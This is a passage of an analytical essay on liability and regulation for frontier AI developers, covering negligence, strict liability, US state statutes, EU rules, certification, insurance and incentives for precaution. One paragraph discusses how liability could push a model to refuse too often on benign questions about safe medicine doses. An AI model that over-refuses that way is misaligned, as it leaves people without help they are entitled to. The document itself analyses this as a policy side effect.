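Tightening the standard equally for every developer is also hard to defend as fair. When all five developers are careful, about three-quarters of those facing the stricter standard have done no harm themselves. Tightening it only for the responsible developer is fairer, but still harsh if that developer took the precaution and was unlucky. The linked penalties that work in Texas are easier to justify because one owner controls all the plants involved, whereas an AI developer cannot hire reviewers for its rivals.

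How far one developer's accident justifies tightening the rule for the others depends on what they have in common. A flaw in a widely used training method may affect them all, but a manager's decision to ignore an alarm may be little evidence of risk at the others. The other developers' records matter too. In the earlier example of people with a 15% or a 5% chance of an accident, one accident raised the probability of the more dangerous case from 50% to 75%. If all five developers use the same technology, which is equally likely to carry either chance, an accident at one and none at the other four would raise that probability only to about 66%.

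A stricter rule for one company does little about dangers that come from competition itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that each devote half their resources to research, with a 75% risk of disaster. If one lab almost stops its research, its rivals cut theirs only to 35% of their resources, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. After an accident caused by such a race, a regulator that restrained only the lab responsible would leave most of the danger in place.

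## Which present and proposed AI rules are static and which adapt

No legislature has yet enacted an adaptive standard for AI like the one in the running example. In December 2026, the rules for developers come mainly from negligence law, three American state statutes and two pieces of European legislation. Proposals would add strict liability, private certification and a government power to block training. Some of these present and proposed rules never change in response to harm, while others can change through courts or officials who have not committed in advance to any particular response.

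### Negligence after a known misuse

Negligence law is partly adaptive. Courts judge a developer by what it could reasonably have foreseen when it acted, so once people know about a kind of misuse, a developer that ignores it is easier to fault. Industry practice also matters. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows strong signs of distress and then commits suicide using information from a model. Several developers now monitor conversations for such signs, and as more do so, it becomes harder for a developer to defend not monitoring.

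When a third party causes the harm, the victim faces three obstacles, the first of which is duty. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care, but judges make exceptions for everyday commerce, so car dealers need not check that their customers have driving licences. Judges are less lenient about very dangerous things. Florida's highest court, for example, recognised a duty to guard stored anthrax against theft and criminal use. A model that helps with homework is closer to the car, and one that can help design a pathogen is closer to the anthrax. There is usually no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close that gap.

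The victim must then prove breach, meaning that a reasonably careful developer would have done more. Finally, the victim must prove that this lack of care, and not just the model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz*, a federal case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects AI plaintiffs with strong evidence of carelessness to get similar leeway, but they may often lack such evidence when precaution is hidden.

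All this takes years, and many cases end without a ruling that could guide anyone. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The court in one of them had ruled only that the claims could proceed. When courts raise the level of due care, they raise it to what a prudent developer would now do. In principle, this is evidence-based tightening, and it adds little to the damages the developer already expects to pay.

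### Why liability may discourage testing

Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage companies from testing their products for dangers, because testing creates records that a victim's lawyers can use to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Such knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when a defendant was reckless. The records may also prove that the company was careful, but the company cannot be sure how a jury will read them.

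The running example illustrates how strong this effect could be. A developer with assets of 40 and a one-in-four chance of losing in court has collectible damages of 10. It neglects the precaution and expects to pay 3. If an alarming test result on file raised its chance of losing to one in two, its collectible damages would be 20, and its expected costs would be 6 whether or not it took the precaution. It would therefore pay up to 3 to avoid running the test. Yet collectible damages of 20 are just enough to make the precaution worth taking.

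Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for chemicals or cars, because regulators can make those manufacturers test their products, while governments rely heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own models. Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation, and evidence of recklessness would still increase jury awards.

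A developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may, in the years before a court decides the case, gamble on risky products that could earn enough to save it. The threat of further damages does little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt. A stricter standard would at least require observable safety measures during those years.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could award victims extra damages if a developer failed to investigate or disclose harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. They could also penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable developer already used. This rule would tighten whenever the most careful company improved its safeguards, even without an accident. It would also let that company raise its rivals' costs, as the cleaner firm does in Denicolò's model.

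Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants outsiders to have legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan wrote that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared.

### The argument over strict liability

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and remain dangerous however carefully people do them. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also argues that negligence law cannot deal with failures that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court could not point to a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted.

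Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury is also unlikely to sympathise with a developer that released a dangerous model because it had no way to make it safe. This reply is persuasive when the danger was obvious before release. It is weaker when the developer knew much more than the jury ever will. Strict liability has an advantage in that case because the jury does not have to reconstruct what the developer knew.

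Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more deeply about benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, but captures little of the value of helpful answers, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil would correct this with subsidies for beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular question, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to administer.

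Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when the harm would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on safety to lower the probability from 2% to 1%, $50 million to lower it to 0.5%, or $200 million to lower it to 0.1%. Under strict liability it would choose the cheapest option, since the next would cost $40 million more and save it only $25 million in expected damages. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give it a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options, because a jury might then find it not negligent.

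The figures support only half of that claim. The developer would spend $50 million if that guaranteed the jury would clear it, because its cheapest option otherwise costs $60 million including expected damages. But if only the $200 million option would clear it, the developer would choose that option only if it had at least $30 billion to lose. The argument also holds only if the jury can verify what the developer did, so it does not extend to hidden precaution.

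For now, the question is mostly one for legislatures. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing anyway, much as it has in computer security.

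### Two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two bills that any state could adopt. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage can be totaled over twelve months. The Tumbler Ridge shooting alone would not qualify, and neither would the harm of 100 in the running example unless it took one of the other forms.

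This rule is fixed, but the amount a developer expects to pay under it changes with the danger. Suppose the harm in the example did qualify and the developer could pay for all of it. With the precaution, it would expect to pay 10. If misusers then learned to bypass the precaution half the time, it would expect to pay 20. The precaution would now save it 10 instead of 20, matching the fall in the expected harm prevented. This adjustment would not require the government to change the rule or notice that misusers had improved.

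The adjustment stops once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the harm grew from 100 to 1,000, a careless developer with 10 in collectible damages would still expect to pay 3. The bill is meant to increase what victims can collect by letting them claim the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model. That helps if a small company modified a large company's model, but not if every developer involved is poor. The bill also voids contracts that pass the cost to customers, and exempts independent businesses that only use or resell the model.

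For models with public weights, liability would cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Tightening a standard after harm cannot affect copies already in circulation, but this rule gives developers a reason to consider the harm before release. Victims would still have to show which model the misuser used. Because that is harder with public weights, Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability may encourage developers to release weights publicly, even though doing so is riskier.

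The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is more adaptive. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other things, whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable ways around them. As misusers share new techniques, more techniques become foreseeable, so the developer has to keep updating its safeguards even if no one has yet been harmed. Following industry best practice or complying with regulations would not be enough by itself to avoid liability.

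Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and records of model behaviour for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted heavily against it. Courts could then verify, after harm occurs, some precautions that are hidden today. But the requirement covers only tests that the developer ran, so it would do little to discourage developers from skipping tests, except where a court finds that the testing was inadequate.

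### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to have a private body check that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue them in tort for what users do with their models. The government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competition would reveal which methods work.

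Misusers would test that claim severely. Ball expects any AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, and notes that developers change their models almost weekly. A certificate describing one model's defences could soon be out of date. Ball therefore proposes overseeing the company rather than each model, so a certifier could examine how quickly the company repairs weaknesses and how well it monitors users. Those are the right things to examine, and a certifier with access to the company's staff and records could see far more of them than a court could.

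It is less clear that certifiers would want to be strict. Developers could choose their certifier, and a certifier that demanded expensive new defences every few months might lose clients to more lenient ones. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they have to work well, because the bargain removes the liability that would otherwise encourage care. As with any complete protection from suit, a developer with 30 in collectible damages would drop the precaution once certified, unless the certifier could verify it.

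A certifier could threaten to withdraw the certificate after harm. Being outside the scheme would cost this developer 7 a year, 4 for the precaution and 3 in expected damages. A one-year suspension would therefore threaten a loss of at most 7, but 20 is needed, so the suspension would have to last at least three years. The scheme would be more convincing if certificates lapsed automatically after serious harm and the protection never covered a developer that had ignored a reported weakness.

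In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, Ball grants that people who want liability to create a "race to the top" in safety have a point.

### The state statutes

California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of these laws, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Developers must review and update their safety frameworks every year. According to Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law*, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according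 to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. Victims cannot sue under the act but keep any claims they have under other law.

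Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same reporting deadlines and maximum penalties as New York's law, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must review their frameworks at least annually and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework requirements. The audit should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and ignore it, but the developer still decides much of what to promise in it.

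None of the three automatically requires stricter safety measures after an incident. The yearly reviews happen whether or not anyone has suffered harm, so the standards are static. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) comes closest to an adaptive provision. It lets the state's AI office consider requiring more information, including after a critical incident, but the office can decline, and the requirements would concern reporting and publication. From January 2028, the office must also publish an annual report recommending any changes the law needs. An incident in February 2028 might therefore not lead to an official recommendation until 2029, which the legislature could ignore.

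The first version of New York's act was more flexible, but lawmakers replaced it before it took effect. According to Counsel Stack, it barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". What counts as unreasonable could have changed with each accident. That version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

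### What a $1 million penalty can induce

A developer takes hidden precaution only if damages and the compliance gap add up to at least $20 million. These statutes create hardly any gap, so a developer with $10 million in collectible damages is about $10 million short. If New York fined it the full $1 million after every harm, it would have $11 million at stake, and precaution would save it an expected $2.2 million but cost $4 million. The $10 million maximum for a first violation in the abandoned version would have been just enough only if the state had been certain to impose all of it after harm and never otherwise.

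The penalties are for breaking the rules, not for causing harm. Even if the developer's framework promised the precaution and the state could verify whether it kept the promise, paying the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation would be cheaper than spending 4 on the precaution. The attorney general could perhaps treat each late repair as a separate violation, and a breach might help victims prove negligence, but the developer could avoid both risks by promising less.

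The example's amounts are illustrative, but the penalties are unlikely to deter real developers any more strongly. California's full requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Low penalties would also be a problem for any state that wanted to add an adaptive standard. Suppose that reporting an incident led to stricter requirements costing a developer 10, and that the state had a 50% chance of discovering a hidden incident. Hiding it would save the developer 10 half the time, so the penalty for hiding it would have to be at least 10 to make reporting worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the state would need a 91% chance of discovering hidden incidents. A mass-casualty attack would probably be discovered anyway, but the theft of a model or a failure inside the company might not be.

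New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file. The section does not authorize the state to refuse renewal after serious harm, a power that could give developers a strong incentive to take precautions.

### The European rules

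The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for injury from a defect without proof of negligence. The manufacturer remains responsible after release for as long as it controls the product, so it can be liable for failing to supply a security update. It also cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. The directive is therefore better suited than American law to harm from the misuse of AI, provided the victim can show that the safeguards were defective.

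The directive adapts in the same way negligence does. A developer can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, and each publicised bypass adds to that knowledge. National courts will decide these cases, so the standard will probably adapt as slowly as it does in the United States.

Regulators enforce the EU's AI Act. Axios reports that enforcement has begun, with fines for companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content, while the more demanding rules for high-risk systems are still to come. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million would more than cover the missing 10 in the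 running example if harm reliably led to the fine. But the fine is for breaching the Act, so a developer that complied and still caused harm would not pay it.

The European Commission can also require such a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could use that power to tighten the rules quickly for one company, and a profitable company would lose far more from a withdrawal than from any American fine. The act does not commit the Commission to using this power after harm of a given size.

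### A power to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger power that would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

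This regime would adapt to assessed danger before anyone suffered harm. If officials blocked training only when the evidence justified it, their limit would change with their beliefs, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The same power could support a threat to overreact, since a blocked training run might cost a developer far more than a fine. That threat would be hard to make credible, because officials who are free to decide each case can always be lenient.

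David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. A leading company could gain from the plan if the cost of evaluators and assessments kept smaller rivals out, or if officials relied on its experts to decide what was risky. But the waiting period would most delay the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to have someone else set the thresholds, but it is not evidence about whether the power would make training safer.

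### Whether any rule commits to overreaction

The table covers the rules in force or due to take effect by January 2027, followed by the proposals.

| Rule | Does the required level of safety respond to harm? | Who decides, and how fast | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, as misuse becomes foreseeable | Judges and juries, over years | Damages if careless |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developer updates its framework yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
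| New York's RAISE Act | No, but the state may require more reporting | Developer sets its framework; state office can add reporting rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Developer reviews its framework yearly; auditors check it from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, plus audit costs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, as defects become discoverable | National courts, over years | Damages if the product is defective |
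| EU AI Act | Only if regulators choose to act | European Commission, possibly quickly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
| Catastrophic-harm bill | It sets no required level; expected damages follow the danger | Courts, after each catastrophe | Damages, as far as it can pay |
| Products bill | Yes, and to new bypasses even without harm | Courts, over years | Damages if the product is defective |
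| Ball's certification scheme | Only if certifiers choose | Private bodies, possibly within months | Cost of certification, but no tort damages for misuse |
| Amodei's proposal | Mainly to assessed risk | Government, before training | Delay or a blocked training run |

None of these rules commits anyone to tightening requirements more than the evidence supports. Some could still produce overreaction, since a frightened jury may demand too much care and an official may withdraw a model that was safe enough. The fastest tightening of 2026 was the June federal order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and the government had announced no such policy beforehand. A developer can respond to that kind of risk only by guessing how officials will behave.

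New York comes closest to having what an adaptive standard would need. It will have incident reports, an office to review them and a register of developers. But its law lacks a second, stricter set of safety measures that takes effect when a developer's model does serious harm.

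## Ways to induce precaution without overreacting

The developer in the running example takes the hidden precaution if Δ(D + G) ≥ c. Overreaction widens the compliance gap (G). A regulator could instead raise collectible damages (D), lower the cost of the precaution (c), or attach consequences to a better signal of carelessness than harm. With collectible damages of 10 and an evidence-based gap of 4, the precaution saves the developer 2.8 but costs 4, so any alternative to overreaction has to close the shortfall of 1.2.

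### A fine instead of a stricter standard

The regulator could fine the developer 6 after harm instead of adding 6 to the gap. The incentive is the same, since 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but a fine only transfers money to the government, while an excessive standard wastes resources. The fine therefore avoids the expected distortion cost of 1.62γ. A fine is also a more believable threat, because collecting it wastes almost nothing, whereas imposing the stricter standard costs society 14.58γ.

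A developer with assets of 10 could not pay damages of 10 and a fine of 6 at once, but it could pay the fine out of future profits over several years. A stricter standard also depends on those profits, because it deters only a developer that expects them. Both approaches require the regulator to connect the harm to the developer. So a stricter standard has an advantage over a fine mainly where the law caps fines, or where a company can escape the debt through bankruptcy and stay in business.

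Companies may lobby to cancel a payment when it falls due. Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* suggests a permanent scheme that pays victims automatically once they show they were harmed. Legislators then don't have to vote for the payment, and the victims lobby to keep the scheme. Logue points out that workers' compensation has survived years of lobbying by employers.

### Reserves and damages above the harm

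Evidence-based tightening is enough to induce precaution once 16 can be collected from the developer, or 36 if misusers bypass the precaution half the time. A regulator could make the developer hold the shortfall in reserve, which is 6 in the first case and 26 in the second. If money in reserve earns 4 percentage points less than it would in the business, this costs the developer 0.24 a year in the first case and 1.04 in the second. With γ at 1, overreaction would cost society 1.62 and 56.5 respectively.

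Reserves keep out start-ups that cannot raise the money, and they do nothing about a rich developer that is unlikely to lose in court. For that developer, courts could award damages greater than the harm. Suppose the developer could pay 400 but has only a one-in-ten chance of being held liable for a harm of 100. Damages equal to the harm give expected collectible damages of 10. Damages of 160 would raise that to 16, and damages of 360 to 36. For expected damages to equal the harm, courts would have to award 1,000, which the developer could not pay.

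Courts do not usually set damages this way. American juries award extra damages for recklessness, and hidden carelessness is hard to prove. Multiplying damages also multiplies what a developer gains by destroying evidence or fighting the case, which could further reduce the low chance of liability that the multiplier was meant to offset.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for a disaster can still pay an insurance premium. Logue imagines a product with a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing $10 million of harm. A maker with $2 million in assets treats each sale as carrying $20 in expected damages, although the expected harm is $100. If the law required full insurance, the premium per sale would be close to $100 regardless of the maker's assets.

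In the running example, full cover should cost a careless developer 30 and a careful one 10, but an insurer that cannot tell them apart will charge both the same. The developer then pays nothing after harm, so the gap has to rise to 20 and the distortion cost to 11.52γ, about seven times its level without insurance. But the insurer does not have to judge precaution perfectly. Combined with the evidence-based gap, a discount of 3.2 for developers that seem careful would be enough if the insurer always recognised the careful ones.

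*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* sets out when insurers reduce harm on balance. They try hardest when they have a few large clients, particularly when a policy covers more than about $100 million. Specialists do better than general insurers, and so do mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Clear and strict liability helps because victims do not have to prove fault, so insurers gain less by helping clients hide evidence of it. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it may have made small releases more frequent.

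Trout concludes that insurance could do much to reduce harm from frontier AI, but only if the law requires the right kind. Under a broad mandate with coverage limits of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the richest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophes, and would bar captives. Since insurers would probably not offer much above $500 million voluntarily, governments should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers supply the cover jointly if the developers do not form one.

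In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would be well placed to judge each other's hidden precaution, and would have a reason to, because they would share the losses. But they are also competitors, and may not want to show each other how their safeguards work.

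The pooled research would help by lowering c, the cost of the precaution. If c were 2.8 instead of 4, evidence-based tightening would be enough to induce the precaution. Car insurance offers a precedent, since insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. But AI developers, unlike carmakers, face opponents who study their defences. If several developers adopt the same defence, a misuser who gets around it at one company can probably do so at the others.

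Insurance is weakest against misuse. Trout doubts that insurers can do much about deliberate crime, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) agrees that they will always struggle to price or control it. The criteria in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) help explain why. An insurable loss should be random, with a probability and severity that can be assessed and a bounded maximum size. Misusers who learn from each failed attempt make losses less random and past claims a poor guide to future ones. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are already withdrawing from AI risks.

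### Making precaution easier to observe

Harm is a crude sign of carelessness, since careful developers sometimes cause it and careless ones often do not. If a regulator can also observe any other sign that is more common among careless developers, it can induce the same precaution with less punishment, or by punishing careful developers less often. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*, after Bengt Holmström's 1979 work.

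Suppose an auditor finds signs of neglect at half of careless developers and one in ten careful ones. With a fine of 3 for a bad finding, a careless developer would expect to pay (0.5 − 0.1) × 3 = 1.2 more than a careful one, which is the missing incentive. The regulator could impose the fine before any harm occurs and keep both standards at the levels the evidence supports.

Investigations after harm can also greatly reduce the distortion caused by overreaction. Suppose investigators find signs of neglect in 80% of cases where the developer was careless and 20% of cases where it was careful. The regulator leaves the standards at 7 and 3, but adds 5.5 to the standard after harm when investigators find such signs. The resulting standard of 12.5 is close to the 12.4 in the original example, but a careful developer now faces it one time in 50 instead of one time in ten. The expected distortion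 cost falls from 1.62γ to 0.30γ.

Investigations matter even more if misusers bypass the precaution half the time, when harm by itself says little about whether the developer was careful.

| Bypass rate | Cost of overreacting to any harm | Cost of overreacting only to harm with signs of neglect | Loss under evidence-based tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62γ | 0.30γ | 16 |
| 0.5 | 56.5γ | 3.4γ | 6 |

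With γ at 1 and a bypass rate of 0.5, overreaction was by far the worst policy. If overreaction depends on an investigation of this quality, it is again better than evidence-based tightening.

All this depends on signs of care that careless developers cannot easily fake. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before Fukushima while practising what other researchers have called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want AI developers to record whether they completed the required steps and also how they engaged with a danger, including capabilities that appeared unexpectedly in training and the reasons for accepting a risk. They also want independent audits modelled on aviation, where companies must document safety-critical software throughout its life so that the authorities can check it.

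Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect careful companies by proving that they took due care, while Ramakrishnan warns that records give victims' lawyers evidence to use against companies. Both effects are likely. Careful developers will expect their records to help them and careless ones will expect to be harmed by theirs, so a voluntary scheme would mostly attract the companies that need it least. A compulsory scheme needs a penalty for missing records. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure and presume a breach of duty if a company refused, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

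Their proposal to cap the liability of certified developers is riskier because, like Ball's scheme, it would weaken the incentive to take precautions that the certifier cannot check.

Evaluators working inside a company could check things that annual auditors, like those Illinois will require from 2028, are likely to miss, such as whether a reviewer's warning reaches someone with the authority to act. But they might come to share the company's view of what is reasonable, particularly if they depend on its goodwill for access. Response times are easier to check from outside. Testers could report weaknesses without revealing that they work for the regulator, then time the repairs. This would directly measure one of the hidden precautions, though only for reported weaknesses.

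### Near misses

Near misses are more common than harm, so a regulator that reacts to them needs a smaller threat. Suppose a careless developer has a 0.6 chance of a serious near miss in a given period and a careful one has a 0.2 chance. Adding 3 to the standard after a near miss would supply the missing incentive of 1.2 (0.4 × 3). The expected distortion cost would be 0.9γ, a little over half the cost of overreacting to harm.

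Often only the developer knows about a near miss. If reporting it brings a stricter standard, the developer will keep quiet. If the regulator forgives every reported near miss, it will hear about more of them, but a careless developer can report them all and never face a stricter standard.

As with other hidden incidents, a regulator can sometimes avoid this choice by punishing concealment more heavily. If it would find half of all unreported near misses, it could add 3 to the standard after a reported near miss and at least 6 after finding an unreported one. The developer would then report near misses and still want to prevent them.

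Even if the penalty for concealment is severe, a developer can still monitor less, just as it can test less before release. Since monitoring is part of the hidden precaution, a rule meant to encourage precaution could reduce it. The regulator can limit this effect by reacting mainly to near misses that others can detect, such as attacks that victims stop in time, and by requiring a minimum amount of monitoring.

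### Warnings that help rivals catch up

Rewards for reporting can have side effects when developers are racing each other. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can take defensive measures, such as repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

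An advanced laboratory loses more when a rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. The rival knows this and reads less into a warning than it would into a randomly chosen test result. A subsidy for warnings leads both advanced and less advanced laboratories to publish more of them. Across a wide range of subsidies, the rival also becomes more likely to speed up after each warning, by just enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories unchanged. A regulator that examined only the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that the race had intensified.

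The table gives results for Ding's numerical example, where the chance of an accident would be 3.6% if nobody could issue warnings.

| Subsidy for a warning | Share of dangers reported | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.3 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.3 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

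A subsidy of about 1.7 minimises accidents. If the subsidy is above about 4.2, warnings do more harm than good. Without a subsidy, warnings always reduce risk in this model. A laboratory must pay to issue a warning and gains only from making a shared accident less likely, so it issues one only if the defensive benefit outweighs the added danger from its rival.

A subsidy is worthwhile only if the laboratory would lose little from an accident. In the example, it would lose 25. If it stood to lose 140 or more, with the other figures unchanged, the best subsidy would be zero. Measures that raise collectible damages therefore reduce the need to reward warnings.

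A confidential channel works better than a larger subsidy. Ding adds the option of reporting to a smaller group of defenders without the rival's knowledge, and sets the subsidy at 3.3 for both kinds of report. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. The larger reduction is still only about 4% of the total risk, and it depends on the confidential reports staying secret.

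The model has no regulator that tightens standards, so fear of stricter rules would add to a developer's fear of rivals. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but Ding acknowledges that one cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

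### When use is the only way to learn

Raising collectible damages can keep anyone from learning how dangerous a new technology is, an effect that the running example omits. If developers or users have to pay for all the harm the technology might do, they may not use it at all.

Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) model this problem in *Learning by Negligence*. A new technology may be harmful, and laboratory tests cannot determine whether it is. If enough people use it in the first period, everyone finds out before the second. Users benefit from the technology by different amounts, and each can take care to reduce any harm.

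Suppose early use would on average leave society worse off by 4, but would reveal whether the technology is harmless. There is a 50% chance that it is, in which case later users will gain 50 in total. If it is harmful, nobody will use it again. Trying it is therefore worth 0.5 × 50 − 4 = 21 to society. Under strict liability nobody would try it, since early users would bear the expected loss and receive none of the later benefit. Under negligence, users who take due care owe nothing if harm occurs, so those with the most to gain will go ahead. The court can adjust the required care until just enough people use the technology to reveal whether it is harmful, although this means requiring more or less care than would be best if there were nothing to learn.

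Earlier studies that favoured strict liability assumed that a company could learn about the danger privately, for example by running more tests. Goeschl and Pfrommer find that negligence is better if the public can learn only from experience, present knowledge would not justify any use, and enough is at stake. If some use is already justified, strict liability is better once the stakes are large enough, because enough people will then use the technology anyway. Strict liability is also best in the second period, when there is nothing left to learn.

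In AI, the argument is strongest for models that developers withhold because they cannot tell how people would misuse them. It is weaker for models that already have millions of users, since lack of experience is no longer the obstacle. It also does not help with hidden precaution, because it depends on a court being able to observe the required care.

The finding that higher stakes favour negligence also depends on how Goeschl and Pfrommer raise the stakes. They increase the benefits and harms together while holding fixed the number of early users needed to reveal the danger, so the losses from the experiment become small compared with the value of what society learns from it. The losses would not be small for a model that could help somebody cause a pandemic, because a single early user could cause most of the harm the experiment was meant to prevent.

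### Catastrophic harm

The alternatives differ most when harm is rare and very large. The next table compares the original example with the earlier variation in which the harm is ten times as large and a tenth as likely. Near misses and audit findings are equally frequent in both.

| Way to supply the missing incentive | Yearly cost if harm is 100 | Yearly cost if harm is 1,000 and a tenth as likely |
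|---|---|---|
| Stricter standard after any harm | 1.62γ | 171γ |
| Stricter standard after harm with signs of neglect | 0.30γ | 28.6γ |
| Stricter standard after a near miss | 0.9γ | 8.6γ |
| Larger reserve to pay damages | 0.24 | 7.4 |
| Fine after a bad audit | Cost of the audit (fine of 3) | Cost of the audit (fine of 9.3) |

When harm is rare, punishments that depend on it have to be enormous, but audits and near misses occur often enough that moderate punishments tied to them are sufficient. The developer can still afford reserves in this example, but it would have to hold an extra 186, and reserves work only if a court is certain to make it pay.

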